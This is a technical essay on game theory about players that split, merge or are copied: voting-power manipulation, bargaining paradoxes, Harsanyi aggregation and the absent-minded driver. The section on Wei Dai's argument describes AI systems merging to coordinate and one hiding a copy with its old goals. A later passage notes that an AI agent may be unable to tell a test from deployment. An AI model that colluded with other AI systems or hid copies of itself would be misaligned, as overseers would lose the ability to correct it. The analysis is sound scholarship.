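The effect of joining forces also depends on the type of agreement. According to Knudsen and Østerdal, Haller compared two types in 1994. In a proxy agreement, one player acts for both, much like in a merger. In an association, a coalition that gains any one member gets the contributions of all. For example, suppose the quota is 4 and A and B have a combined Shapley value of 2/3. A proxy agreement lowers this to 1/2, and an association lowers it to 1/3 because L then needs only one of them to get both votes. Derks and Tijs (2000) studied what happens when players divide into groups and every group merges, and found conditions under which a group's merger raises its Shapley value.

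### How much a split can change, and how hard it is to find

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can multiply a player's Shapley value by at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the original number of players. For three players the limit is 1.5, which L reaches when the quota is 4.

A split can also divide the value by up to (*n* + 1)/2. It can't reduce the value further because, in any order where the undivided player is decisive, replacing it with its two parts side by side makes one of them decisive, whichever comes first. Each such order therefore gives two orders in which a part is decisive. But *n* + 1 players have *n* + 1 times as many orders as *n* players, so the parts together keep at least 2/(*n* + 1) of the original value. With 99 players before the split, a player can therefore almost double its payoff or be left with a fiftieth of it.

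For the Banzhaf index, the gain is again at most a factor of 2. Aziz and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a factor of *n*, but the worst loss they found is smaller than that. Suppose 99 shareholders have one vote each, another has 200, and the quota is 150. The large shareholder decides everything alone and has an index of 1. If it splits into two players with 100 votes each, neither can pass a plan alone, and their joint index is about 0.20.

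The same split can lower a player's Shapley value and raise its Banzhaf index. Suppose one shareholder has two votes, four others have one each and the quota is 5. If the large shareholder splits into two shareholders with one vote each, its total Shapley value falls from 0.40 to 0.33, while its total Banzhaf index rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

Finding a profitable split can be difficult. Suppose three large shareholders have 8, 16 and 24 votes, two small ones have 1 and 2, and the quota is 27. The shareholder with 2 votes is decisive only if the other small shareholder and large shareholders with exactly 24 votes, half of the large shareholders' total, have already joined. This is possible because 8 + 16 = 24, and the Shapley value of the 2 votes is 1/12. Splitting them into two single votes raises their combined value to 1/10. If the largest shareholder instead has 40 votes and the quota is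 35, the large shareholders' votes can't be divided into two equal halves, so the 2 votes are worthless whether split or not.

To tell whether a split is profitable, the small shareholder has to know whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aziz and colleagues use it to show that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard under both rules, as is deciding whether a given merger is profitable. Rey and Rothe (2014), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games Is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, strengthen the result for splitting by showing that the problem is hard for PP, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

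These results offer little protection in practice because they concern the worst case and rely on very large numbers of votes. If nobody has more than a few hundred votes, a computer can check every two-way split. Aziz and colleagues also describe a method that estimates the values and requires only that the manipulator have few votes.

A player may also annex another, taking its votes without compensation. This is easier to justify than a voluntary merger, because the new payoff only has to exceed what the annexing player had before. Annexation never lowers the annexing player's Shapley value, but it can lower its Banzhaf index. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, the quota is 11 and the players have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes. If the largest player annexes a player with one vote, its Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472.

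### Two who bargain as one

John Harsanyi noted in 1977 that people can weaken their position by bargaining together, which is known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three parties can share 1 if they all agree, and otherwise get nothing. Nash's bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of gains, so each party gets 1/3. If two of them bargain as one, there are only two gains to multiply, and the product is largest when each side gets 1/2. The pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each member.

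In the merger paradox in markets, the merged firm loses because its rivals expand. The third party here behaves as it did before the merger, so the loss comes from applying the rule to two sides instead of three.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues model a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing is produced unless everyone agrees, but can benefit them in other games. In the vote with a quota of 3, for example, L can earn 1 with either A or B. If A and B merge, L can no longer make them compete, and their joint Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

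Their explanation of the paradox, in a 2004 article, is that treating a group as one bargainer reduces several "rights to talk" to one, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, turned this idea into a procedure. A randomly chosen member of each group makes a proposal to the group. If every group accepts its member's proposal, one of these proposals is selected at random, with probability proportional to the group's size, and the other groups vote on it. This weighting preserves the members' rights to talk. In the three-party example, the pair's proposal is selected two times out of three, and the pair gets 2/3 on average.

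In a richer example, two traders can earn 2 together, a third can earn 2.69 alone, and all three can earn 5.19. The first two expect 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they bargain as a pair, they get 2 plus part of the 0.5 that an agreement with the third adds. An equal split of the 0.5 between the two sides gives each member of the pair 1.125, which is less than they expect separately. Weighting each side by its size gives the pair two thirds of the 0.5, so each member gets 1.167. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version, proves that weighting groups by size removes the paradox in all convex games.

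If groups count as single bargainers, their members may prefer to leave. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, let each member of one group choose whether to stay or bargain alone. Each player receives the Owen value, which is like the Shapley value but uses only orders in which the members of each group join one after another. In the three-party example there are four such orders. The outsider is decisive in two and each member of the pair in one, so each member gets 1/4 but would get 1/3 by leaving.

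Under certain payment rules, if players join or leave a coalition one at a time, and only when they gain by it, the process always stops. This is because the gains and losses of the players who move add up to zero over any series of changes that ends where it began, so a series of gains can't return to its starting point. Under some other payment rules, players can keep leaving and rejoining forever.

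People may not bargain as these models predict. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports an experiment in which two players could bargain with a third separately or together. The theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one of the two had an interest in bargaining together. Many pairs bargained together anyway, which had no significant effect on their payoffs but lowered the third player's.

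A drawback of giving groups weight by size is that it rewards members who contribute nothing. Suppose two parties can share 1 if they agree. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, each gets 1/2, but if one brings a companion who adds nothing, that pair gets 2/3 and the other party gets 1/3. Vidal-Puga defends this by arguing that such a companion may still have bargaining power. But if companions can be false names, a party that registers nine of them would get 10/11.

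### Paying for skills

Another approach is to divide a coalition's worth among the skills and resources that its members contribute. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues call both of these skills and define the characteristic function over them. Each identity declares some skills, and the rule gives each skill a share of the worth. An agent's payoff is then the same whether it declares its skills under one name, splits them among several, or poses with another agent as a single player.

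An agent can still gain by hiding a skill. Suppose a job worth 1 requires skill *a* and either *b* or *c*. The Shapley value is 2/3 for *a* and 1/6 each for *b* and *c*, as in the vote with a quota of 3. An agent who has both *b* and *c* gets their sum, 1/3. If it declares only *b*, then *a* and *b* are both necessary and it gets 1/2.

*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) removes this incentive. Its rule first calculates each skill's Shapley value with every skill on a complete list present. It then divides the worth among the skills the agents declare, in proportion to these fixed values. If an agent declares only *b*, its fixed value is 1/6 out of a declared total of 5/6, so it gets 1/5, which is less than the 1/3 it would get for declaring both its skills.

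However, the rule sometimes pays for useless skills. Suppose a job worth 1 requires either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d*. If only *a*, *b* and *d* are present, *d* is useless but still gets 1/3. Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid such payments if it distributes the whole worth and gives nobody a reason to hide skills. If useless skills earned nothing, an agent with *a*, *b* and *c* could hide *c*, which would make another agent's *d* useless, and collect the whole 1. To discourage this, the rule would have to pay the agent 1 for declaring all three skills, which would leave nothing for *d*. The same argument applies to each of the four skills, so the rule would pay nothing for any of them and fail to distribute the worth.

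In simulations with random games of 3 to 12 skills, Ohta and colleagues found that their rule differed from the ordinary Shapley value by about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rule is much easier to compute and store than an earlier solution based on the core.

If each vote in the shareholder example counts as a skill, L gets 1/2 under either quota, whether or not it splits. The rule therefore does not account for the veto L has when it holds two votes together and the quota is 3.

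Ohta and colleagues assume that agents can't claim skills they don't have, and that no two identities can claim the same skill. The second assumption is a problem for software. A rule that never rewards hiding a skill can still reward adding one that nobody needs. Suppose *c* is a copy of *b*, and the complete list contains both. An agent that has only *b* gets 1/5, but if it makes the copy and declares both, it gets 1/3, although the job is still worth 1.

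## Players that fuse into one agent

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single mass with many nuclei, and both parts survive if someone cuts it in two. If an experimenter cuts off the front few millimetres as it creeps towards food, the small piece can eat the food alone, or rejoin the large mass first and share. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for a game theory in which players can change how many players there are. If the small piece rejoins, it is no longer a separate decision-maker, and the payoffs that guided its choice stop mattering.

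Suppose the food is worth 12, and the small piece has a mass of 1 and the rest a mass of 9. The piece gets 12 per unit of mass if it eats alone and 1.2 if it rejoins first, so a piece that maximised its own nutrition would eat first. In a pilot study also titled *Physarum polycephalum*, however, new pieces strongly preferred to rejoin before eating. This would make sense if the piece acts for the whole organism, but neighbouring pieces may simply tend to fuse. Varying the amount of food and the distance to the large mass could help distinguish these explanations.

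A very early embryo also has no fixed number of individuals, since if someone scratches it, each island of cells can become an embryo of its own. Abramsky and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the mathematics for systems that add or remove "selves" in real time does not yet exist. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because fluid-agent games and branching games both let the number of players change. But merging poses a problem that these models avoid, because the players who choose to merge will not be there afterwards.

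### Merge and split as moves

An interview in Nautilus describes the slime mould's choice as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which players can also split and merge. The comparison is loose, because only the small piece has a choice. Abramsky and colleagues also mention an actual game of this type, by Shreesha and colleagues (2025), which extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma between neighbours by letting each individual merge or split as well as cooperate or defect.

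Any such game needs rules for how a merged player chooses and what it earns. Suppose X, Y and Z each play a prisoner's dilemma against both of the others. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If everyone defects, each player earns 2 in total. Now X and Y merge, and the merged player keeps defecting against Z. The result depends on whether the game between X and Y still pays, and on whether the merged player meets Z once or twice:

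| Rule | X and Y together | Z |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 4 | 2 |
| Internal game still pays, two games against Z | 8 | 2 |
| Internal game still pays, one game against Z | 7 | 1 |
| Internal game disappears, two games against Z | 2 | 2 |
| Internal game disappears, one game against Z | 1 | 1 |

If the game between two players still produces payoffs after they merge, the merged player controls both sides and collects 3 + 3. If that game disappears, merging lowers their total payoff. A modeller can therefore make merging attractive or unattractive just by choosing the payoff rule, so we can't conclude much from a simulation in which players tend to merge until we know that rule.

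Nash equilibrium is also a poor test for mergers, because it only checks whether one player could gain by changing strategy alone, and a merger takes two. If an offer to merge achieves nothing unless the other player also offers, then neither player offering can be an equilibrium even when both would gain from merging.

A modeller could still list X, Y, Z and the potential merged player XY from the start, as the proof for fluid games does with unborn agents. If the game has finitely many rounds and moves, Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium. But the modeller must also assign X a payoff for the time after the merger, when it can no longer act. If that payoff is 0, X will refuse to merge and keep its 2. If X receives half of what XY earns, it gets 4 or 3.5 under the two profitable rules and will agree. An equilibrium exists in both cases, but the theorem doesn't explain why a player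 should value what happens after it has ceased to exist, or how much.

### Mergers that nobody chooses

Some models use the words "merge" and "split" without removing any players. In *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026), a fixed set of agents keeps regrouping. Agents with a negative Shapley value must leave their coalition, and coalitions merge when this raises their joint worth.

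Other models let units merge into larger ones but don't model the decision to merge. In *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games*, Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev (2019) study a few large players, such as a regulator, who act on many small ones. Their applications include firms or banks that merge and split. In this part of their theory, each small player changes state at random rather than choosing rationally for itself. The rates of change can depend on how all the other small players are distributed across states, and the large players influence these rates. When there are very many small players, the randomness averages out, and ordinary differential equations describe the whole population.

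To apply this to mergers, one can count how many companies there are of each size. When a company with two plants merges with one that has three, both disappear and a company with five plants appears. Suppose there are 1,000 plants. Each pair of companies merges at a rate of 0.001 a year, and a company with *k* plants breaks in two at a rate of 0.25(*k* − 1) a year. With *M* companies, mergers and break-ups balance when, approximately,

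*M*²/2,000 = 0.25 × (1,000 − *M*).

The model settles at 500 companies, with about 125 mergers and 125 break-ups a year. If a regulator blocks five out of every eight mergers, it settles at about 667 instead. The regulator can be a player with its own payoff, but the companies in this example have no goals, so the model needs no rule for combining goals when companies merge. Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev also consider small players who do optimise. Part of a small player's state then changes through its own decisions, and part through large players and chance encounters. For example, a modeller could let companies choose their prices but leave mergers outside their control.

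In biology, natural selection can determine whether individuals form a group, without any of them deciding to. Tarnita, Taubes and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary construction by staying together and coming together*, distinguish offspring that never leave their parent from independent individuals that join up. In one of their models of staying together, type A offspring stay with probability *q*, while type B offspring always leave. If single units of both types reproduce at a rate of 1, and every A group with two or more members produces new units at a rate of *a*, then A displaces B when *a* is greater than 2/(1 − *q*). When half the offspring stay, the average group has two members, but a group must produce new units at a rate above 4, more than twice the combined rate of two separate units. The threshold is this high because half of the new A units start alone, with no advantage, and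 a group of five produces no more than a pair.

Agents that come together to form a group do not automatically share a goal, and they may exploit each other. Tarnita and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation in such groups needs some further mechanism to support it.

A group can play games against other groups while its members compete with each other. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, place groups on a ring and have each play a prisoner's dilemma against its two neighbours. The group's strategy is the average cooperation level of its members, who also play a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Members who cooperate less have more offspring. Groups split or die out depending on how they fare against other groups, and each split replaces a neighbouring group, so the number of groups stays constant. Cooperation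 can survive in these simulations, although defection has the advantage both within and between groups. Cooperation does best when groups compete with their neighbours and not with the whole ring. Each group has a strategy and a payoff, but it doesn't choose its strategy or control its members.

### Redrawing the line between players

The theory of open games, which builds large games from smaller ones, comes closer to describing a merged player. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) adds an explicit account of who the players are. It divides a game into an arena and a selection function. The arena describes how strategies lead to moves and outcomes lead to rewards. The selection function takes the reward for each strategy and returns the strategies the player would accept, usually those with the highest reward.

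Each player has its own selection function. The "Nash product" combines these functions by accepting a pair of strategies (*x*, *y*) if the first player accepts *x* given *y* and the second accepts *y* given *x*. This reproduces Nash equilibrium. To merge the players, a modeller keeps the arena unchanged and uses a single selection function for the pair of strategies.

Suppose two players each choose left or right. Both receive 1 if they both choose left, 2 if they both choose right, and 0 otherwise. As separate players, they have an equilibrium in which both choose left, because neither gains by switching alone. A single player who makes both choices would switch both and get 2. Capucci and colleagues give a three-player example in which an equilibrium likewise disappears when one player makes the moves of two who always receive equal rewards.

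If the original players have different rewards, the modeller can use an operation called reparametrisation. It converts the new player's strategy into strategies for the old players, and converts the old players' rewards into a reward for the new player. In the network game, adding the two users' payoffs again leads to (C, C). If the merged player's reward is only the first user's payoff, it chooses (D, C), which gives the first user no delay and the second a delay of 4.

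A modeller can use open games to represent a game before and after a merger and compare the equilibria. But the modeller does the regrouping, and the players cannot choose to merge as a move in the game. The modeller also has to decide how the adapter combines the players' rewards.

### Adding up two sets of goals

In 1955, John Harsanyi argued for combining goals by addition. His aggregation theorem assumes that two parties and their joint agent all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that the joint agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever both parties are. Under these assumptions, the joint agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant. If the joint agent also prefers any change that helps one party and doesn't hurt the other, both weights are positive.

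The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the agent's utility for a prospect can depend only on the two parties' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two prospects gives each party the average of its utilities for them. An agent that maximises expected utility must also value the toss at the average of its own utilities for the two prospects. The same holds for a biased coin, with the averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. The agent's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant, because no other function has this property.

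The theorem does not determine the weights. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying one party's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. A small change in the weights can also greatly change what the joint agent does. Suppose it manages 100 hectares for one party who wants wheat and another who wants forest, and each hectare adds the same utility whichever party gets it. The agent plants only wheat if the weights are 0.51 for wheat and 0.49 for forest, but is indifferent between all possible divisions if the weights are equal. It will reliably choose an even division only if extra hectares are worth less to a party that already has many.

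### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's result requires shared probabilities. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch asked how a joint agent should act if the parties have different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch showed that a joint agent following such a policy has to shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

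Suppose Ann and Ben share a farm and build an agent with equal weights to divide the harvest. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. The agent maximises

0.5 × (0.9 × Ann's utility if it rains + 0.1 × Ann's utility if it is dry) + 0.5 × (0.1 × Ben's utility if it rains + 0.9 × Ben's utility if it is dry).

The terms for rain are 0.45 times Ann's utility and 0.05 times Ben's, so the weights after a rainy day are 9 to 1 in Ann's favour. After a dry day they are 9 to 1 in Ben's favour. If both parties treat the days as independent and keep the same probabilities, a second rainy day makes the weights 81 to 1 in Ann's favour, while a dry day after a rainy one makes them equal again.

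Suppose the harvest is 100 sacks and each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, so doubling a small share is worth as much as doubling a large one. The agent then divides the harvest in proportion to the weights. Ann gets 90 sacks after rain and 10 after a dry day, and Ben gets the reverse. Before they know the weather, each considers this as good as a guaranteed 72 sacks. An agent that kept the weights equal would give each only 50, so both prefer the agent that shifts the weights.

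The arrangement is effectively a bet that both parties expect to win. If the true probability of rain is 1/2, it is worth only as much to each of them as 30 sacks for certain, and they would have done better with the equal split. Some economists therefore doubt that this kind of agreement should count in a policy's favour. If Ann and Ben disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't, they should also share what they know before they settle the agent's policy.

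*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops this result and tests a simple agent of this kind in simulation. The joint agent can also be viewed as an ordinary agent that is unsure whose world it lives in. It starts 50 per cent confident that it lives in Ann's world, where Ann's beliefs are right and only her utility counts, and 50 per cent confident that it lives in Ben's. After rain, Bayes' rule raises its confidence in Ann's world to 90 per cent. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty can therefore find the joint agent's policy.

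### Merging in place of promises

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AI systems may be able to coordinate much more easily than people. People who make a deal keep their separate goals, so they have to watch each other and punish cheating. Two AI systems with explicit utility functions could instead merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of both functions, which would leave no one with a reason to break the deal.

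Before they merge, each system has to verify that the new agent is what the other says it is. In one proposal, which Dai credits to Tim Freeman, the two systems together build a machine that runs an agreed program, with both watching the construction, and then shut down and hand over their resources. This shows which program the machine runs, but not how the program will behave. The method would help most if the program's goals were written explicitly in its code. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and researchers can't reliably read their goals from the numbers inside them.

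Each party also has to check that the other has handed over everything. If Ann hides 20 of the 100 sacks and the agent divides the remaining 80 equally, she ends up with 60 and Ben with 40. Software could similarly hold back a copy of itself that still has the old goals.

Players also have to agree on the weights before they merge, though merging can make that agreement easier to keep. Suppose Ann and Ben would each get 30 sacks by farming alone, and for the moment they agree about the weather. They both gain from a merger if Ann's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, so they can still bargain hard over the 40 sacks in between. Ann could also exaggerate what she would get alone. If Ben believes she could get 50 sacks, he may accept a weight for her of at least 0.5.

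A merger also takes away each party's option to leave. Suppose Ann and Ben again disagree about whether it will rain, and it does. The agent now owes Ben 10 sacks, though he could get 30 alone. If he could still leave, the agent would have to offer him at least 30, and Ann would get 70 instead of 90. If it stayed dry, their shares would be reversed. Before the weather is known, each would value a merger with the right to leave at about 64 sacks and one without it at about 72, so both gain by giving up that right. But the party that turns out to be wrong can then lose almost everything, and if the new agent has a flaw, neither original is left to correct it.

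Two agents could instead sign a binding contract that divides the harvest in the same way, and both would continue to exist. The case for merging is therefore strongest when inspecting the new agent once takes the parties fewer resources than enforcing a contract for as long as it lasts.

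## Copies that share one policy

Merging two agents turns two decision-makers into one, but copying an agent does not necessarily add one, because both instances run the same policy. Whether a game should list the copies as one player or two depends on two separate questions. The first is whether they share a decision, so that one choice fixes what both do. The second is whether they share a payoff, so that each cares about the total and not only about its own part.

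### Shared decisions and shared payoffs

Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the merger example. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Each copy wants its own payoff | Both copies want the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate decisions** | Both defect and earn 1 each | Both cooperate and earn 3 each |
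| **One decision for both** | Both cooperate and earn 3 each | Both cooperate and earn 3 each |

If the copies decide separately and each wants to maximize only its own payoff, they face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If they decide separately but both want to maximize the total payoff, each should cooperate whatever the other does, because the total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. If one decision covers both copies, neither can defect alone, so the choice is between cooperating for 3 each and defecting for 1 each.

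Either kind of sharing is therefore enough in this game, but not in every game. In the earlier game where both players did best by choosing right, two separate players could get stuck on left even if they shared a payoff, and only a single decision-maker was sure to avoid this.

Sharing a decision can also be a handicap. Suppose a lone defector earns 8 instead of 5. The best total is now 8, with one copy cooperating and the other defecting, but one policy can't give different roles to two copies that observe the same things. It can only randomise. If it cooperates with probability *p*, and each copy draws its own random number, each expects

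3*p*² + 8*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*².

The average payoff is highest when each copy cooperates with probability *p* = 3/4. Each copy then earns 3.25 on average, compared with 3 if they always cooperate. If someone labels the copies A and B, the policy "cooperate if A, defect if B" raises the average to 4. The copies still share one policy, but they act differently because each observes a different label.

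The copies can reach 3.25 only if their random numbers are independent. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value, called the seed. Two copies with the same seed draw the same numbers, so they always act alike and can get at most 3 each.

The combination of one decision and separate payoffs is the most disputed of the four. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an action causes, an instance takes the other's action as given and defects, since defecting earns it more whatever the other does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which also counts what an action indicates, such as a copy's choice, an instance expects the other to act as it does and so cooperates. The two theories differ on whether the instances are making one decision or two.

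### One player who forgets

If the copies share both a decision and a payoff, a game can represent them as one player that acts several times and cannot tell the occasions apart. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot distinguish, so the player's strategy must be the same at all of them. A player has perfect recall if it always remembers which information sets it has passed through and what it did there, and imperfect recall otherwise.

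*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists copies among the cases this model covers, because one copy may not know what another has just learned. Its example is an AI agent that developers test in simulation before they use it. If the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world, it has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test. Some programs also forget by design. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker ignored some details of earlier play, which left more computing power for the present position.

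The idea that one forgetful player can represent many agents goes back to Isbell in 1957. According to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, he described an organisation whose members have the same interests, act at different times, and follow instructions that must be simple.

Isbell also showed that such a player can do better by randomising than with any fixed strategy if a single play of the game can pass through the same information set twice, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Otherwise some fixed strategy is always at least as good. The two copies in the game with a payoff of 8 act like one absentminded player, so randomising can earn 3.25 while the best fixed strategy earns 3. But the player has to randomise afresh at each decision. Tossing one coin in advance for all decisions, like giving copies the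 same seed, never beats the best fixed strategy when nobody else is playing.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

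If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the trip is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always exiting. The driver is like two copies that share one policy and one payoff, except that the second acts only if the first continues.

Now suppose he reaches an exit. In 300 trips under this plan, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first. (Players in a game of unknown size reason in the same way about how many others there are.) If he now reconsiders, and can choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

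0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*).

This is 1.6 under the old plan but 1.8 if *p* is 1/3. He seems to gain by changing the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. Yet if he continues with probability 1/3 at both exits, his expected payoff for the whole trip is only 1. The calculation assumes that if he is at the second exit, he followed the old plan at the first, where he would have had the same reason to abandon it.

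Piccione and Rubinstein show that a driver who reasons like this would stick with only one plan, continuing with probability 4/9. That plan is not the best one, because the trip is then worth only about 1.19.

### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. Their argument, as reported in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognising that any reasoning that is right at one exit is also right at the other.

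Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he leaves the highway now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. If he continues, the rest of the trip is worth 4/3 + 2/3, or 2, from the first exit and 1 from the second, so continuing also gives him 1.6 on average. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues conclude that, for this problem in general, the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the exits.

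Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan passes this test in every single-player problem where the player may randomise. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample for cases where the player's knowledge does not divide the decision points into separate groups. For example, a driver might know where he is at one exit but be unable to rule out either exit when he is at the other.

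A plan can pass the test without being the best one, and without randomisation there may be no plan that passes. Wei Dai makes both points in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. If the driver always continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving is worth 2 instead of 1. If he always exits, he must be at the first, and he would get home by continuing. Dai argues that the driver should work out the best plan and carry it out, without asking which exit he is at. For copies, this means choosing one program for all the instances and judging it by their combined result.

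Piccione and Rubinstein remained unconvinced, and restated the problem for a driver who follows a computer program. At each exit, after the program makes its decision, the driver can replace it with one that always continues with some other probability. If the original program continues with probability 2/3, the driver appears to gain by replacing it with one that continues with probability 1/3.

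Rewriting a program that other instances will run differs from choosing one action because it changes what happens at later exits. But the offer to rewrite the program appears at both exits, and a driver who accepts it at one will accept it at the other. Accepting is therefore part of the plan from the start, and a plan that includes it is worth 1 rather than 4/3.

Halpern supposes that the driver reconsiders only when he first reaches an exit. He then knows where he is, and the original plan is still best. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that modellers should never put two points on the same path in one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents who share a payoff, decide separately and are equally likely to be at the first exit. If both agents use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3.

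But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, they get 0 when the exiting agent moves first and 4 when it moves second, an average of 2. Neither agent gains by switching. The original driver can't achieve this, for the same reason that unlabelled copies couldn't average 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting instances and counting outcomes

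The driver also values his trip more at an exit than at the bar, even if he never changes his plan. Grove and Halpern noticed that at the bar he should accept any offer above 4/3 to call off the trip, while at an exit he would want at least 1.6. The value is higher at an exit because trips that reach the second exit count twice, and only those trips earn anything.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the paradox to this way of counting, which matches the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Thirders hold that when she wakes she should give the one-waking case probability 1/3, because two of the three possible wakings belong to the other case. "Halfers" keep the probability at 1/2, and Schwarz argues that a halfer driver faces no paradox.

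Piccione and Rubinstein considered similar beliefs, in which each trip keeps its original probability and divides it equally among the exits it passes. They still found a conflict. A driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 then believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and would prefer to continue with probability 5/12. But this calculation applies the rule only to where he is now, and uses the ordinary chances for the rest of the trip. If he also gives every complete trip its original probability, the trip is worth 4/3 at an exit, as it was at the bar, and the conflict disappears.

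Halfers can accept bets that lose on average, though. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one instance runs or two copies do, and each instance can take a bet that wins 1.10 if it is alone and loses 1 if it is not. Accepting loses 0.45 on average, because both copies take the loss. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a halfer in an equivalent case accepts, since 1.10 × 1/2 is more than 1 × 1/2.

The fault lies in the combination of this belief with a decision rule that considers one instance's result at a time. Add a second bet, which is the same except that a lone instance wins 3. Accepting it gains 0.50 on average. The instances expect:

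| Probability of being alone | Results counted | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | This instance's | −0.30 | +0.33 |
| 1/2 | This instance's | **+0.05** | +1.00 |
| 1/2 | All instances' | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 | All instances' | −0.97 | **−0.33** |

The figures in bold lead to the wrong decision. A thirder who considers only its own result chooses correctly, as does a halfer who takes into account that all the copies will do the same. An agent chooses wrongly if it counts the second copy in both its beliefs and its results, or in neither.

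### One player for each information set

Gilboa's two agents are a special case of the agent form, an older method that assigns each information set in a game to a separate player. All the players that replace one original player receive that player's payoff. Tewolde and colleagues credit the idea to Harold Kuhn's 1953 work. Reinhard Selten made it a standard tool in 1975, when he used it to define equilibria that withstand small, independent mistakes at different decision points.

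Splitting a player in this way leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged if no play can pass through two of that player's information sets. Suppose a shop sets one price for rainy days and another for dry days, and the game lasts a single day. The shop's expected payoff is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one of the prices. If changing both prices would raise the sum, changing at least one of them alone would too.

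This changes if one play can pass through several information sets. Suppose one player chooses left or right twice, remembers the first choice, and gets 1 for left both times, 2 for right both times and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to choose right both times. But the agent form also has a Nash equilibrium worth only 1, in which the second decision would be left even after right. The first agent then prefers left, so the agent who would act after right never acts, and its choice doesn't affect the payoff. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because that agent would choose right if it did act, just as nobody would carry out the threat to spawn in the fluid game.

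Piccione and Rubinstein report that this works generally under perfect recall. When the player also knows every earlier move, the subgame-perfect equilibria of the agent form lead to the same play as the best strategies. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1993) showed the same for problems with hidden information, using sequential equilibrium, a related concept that also requires consistent beliefs.

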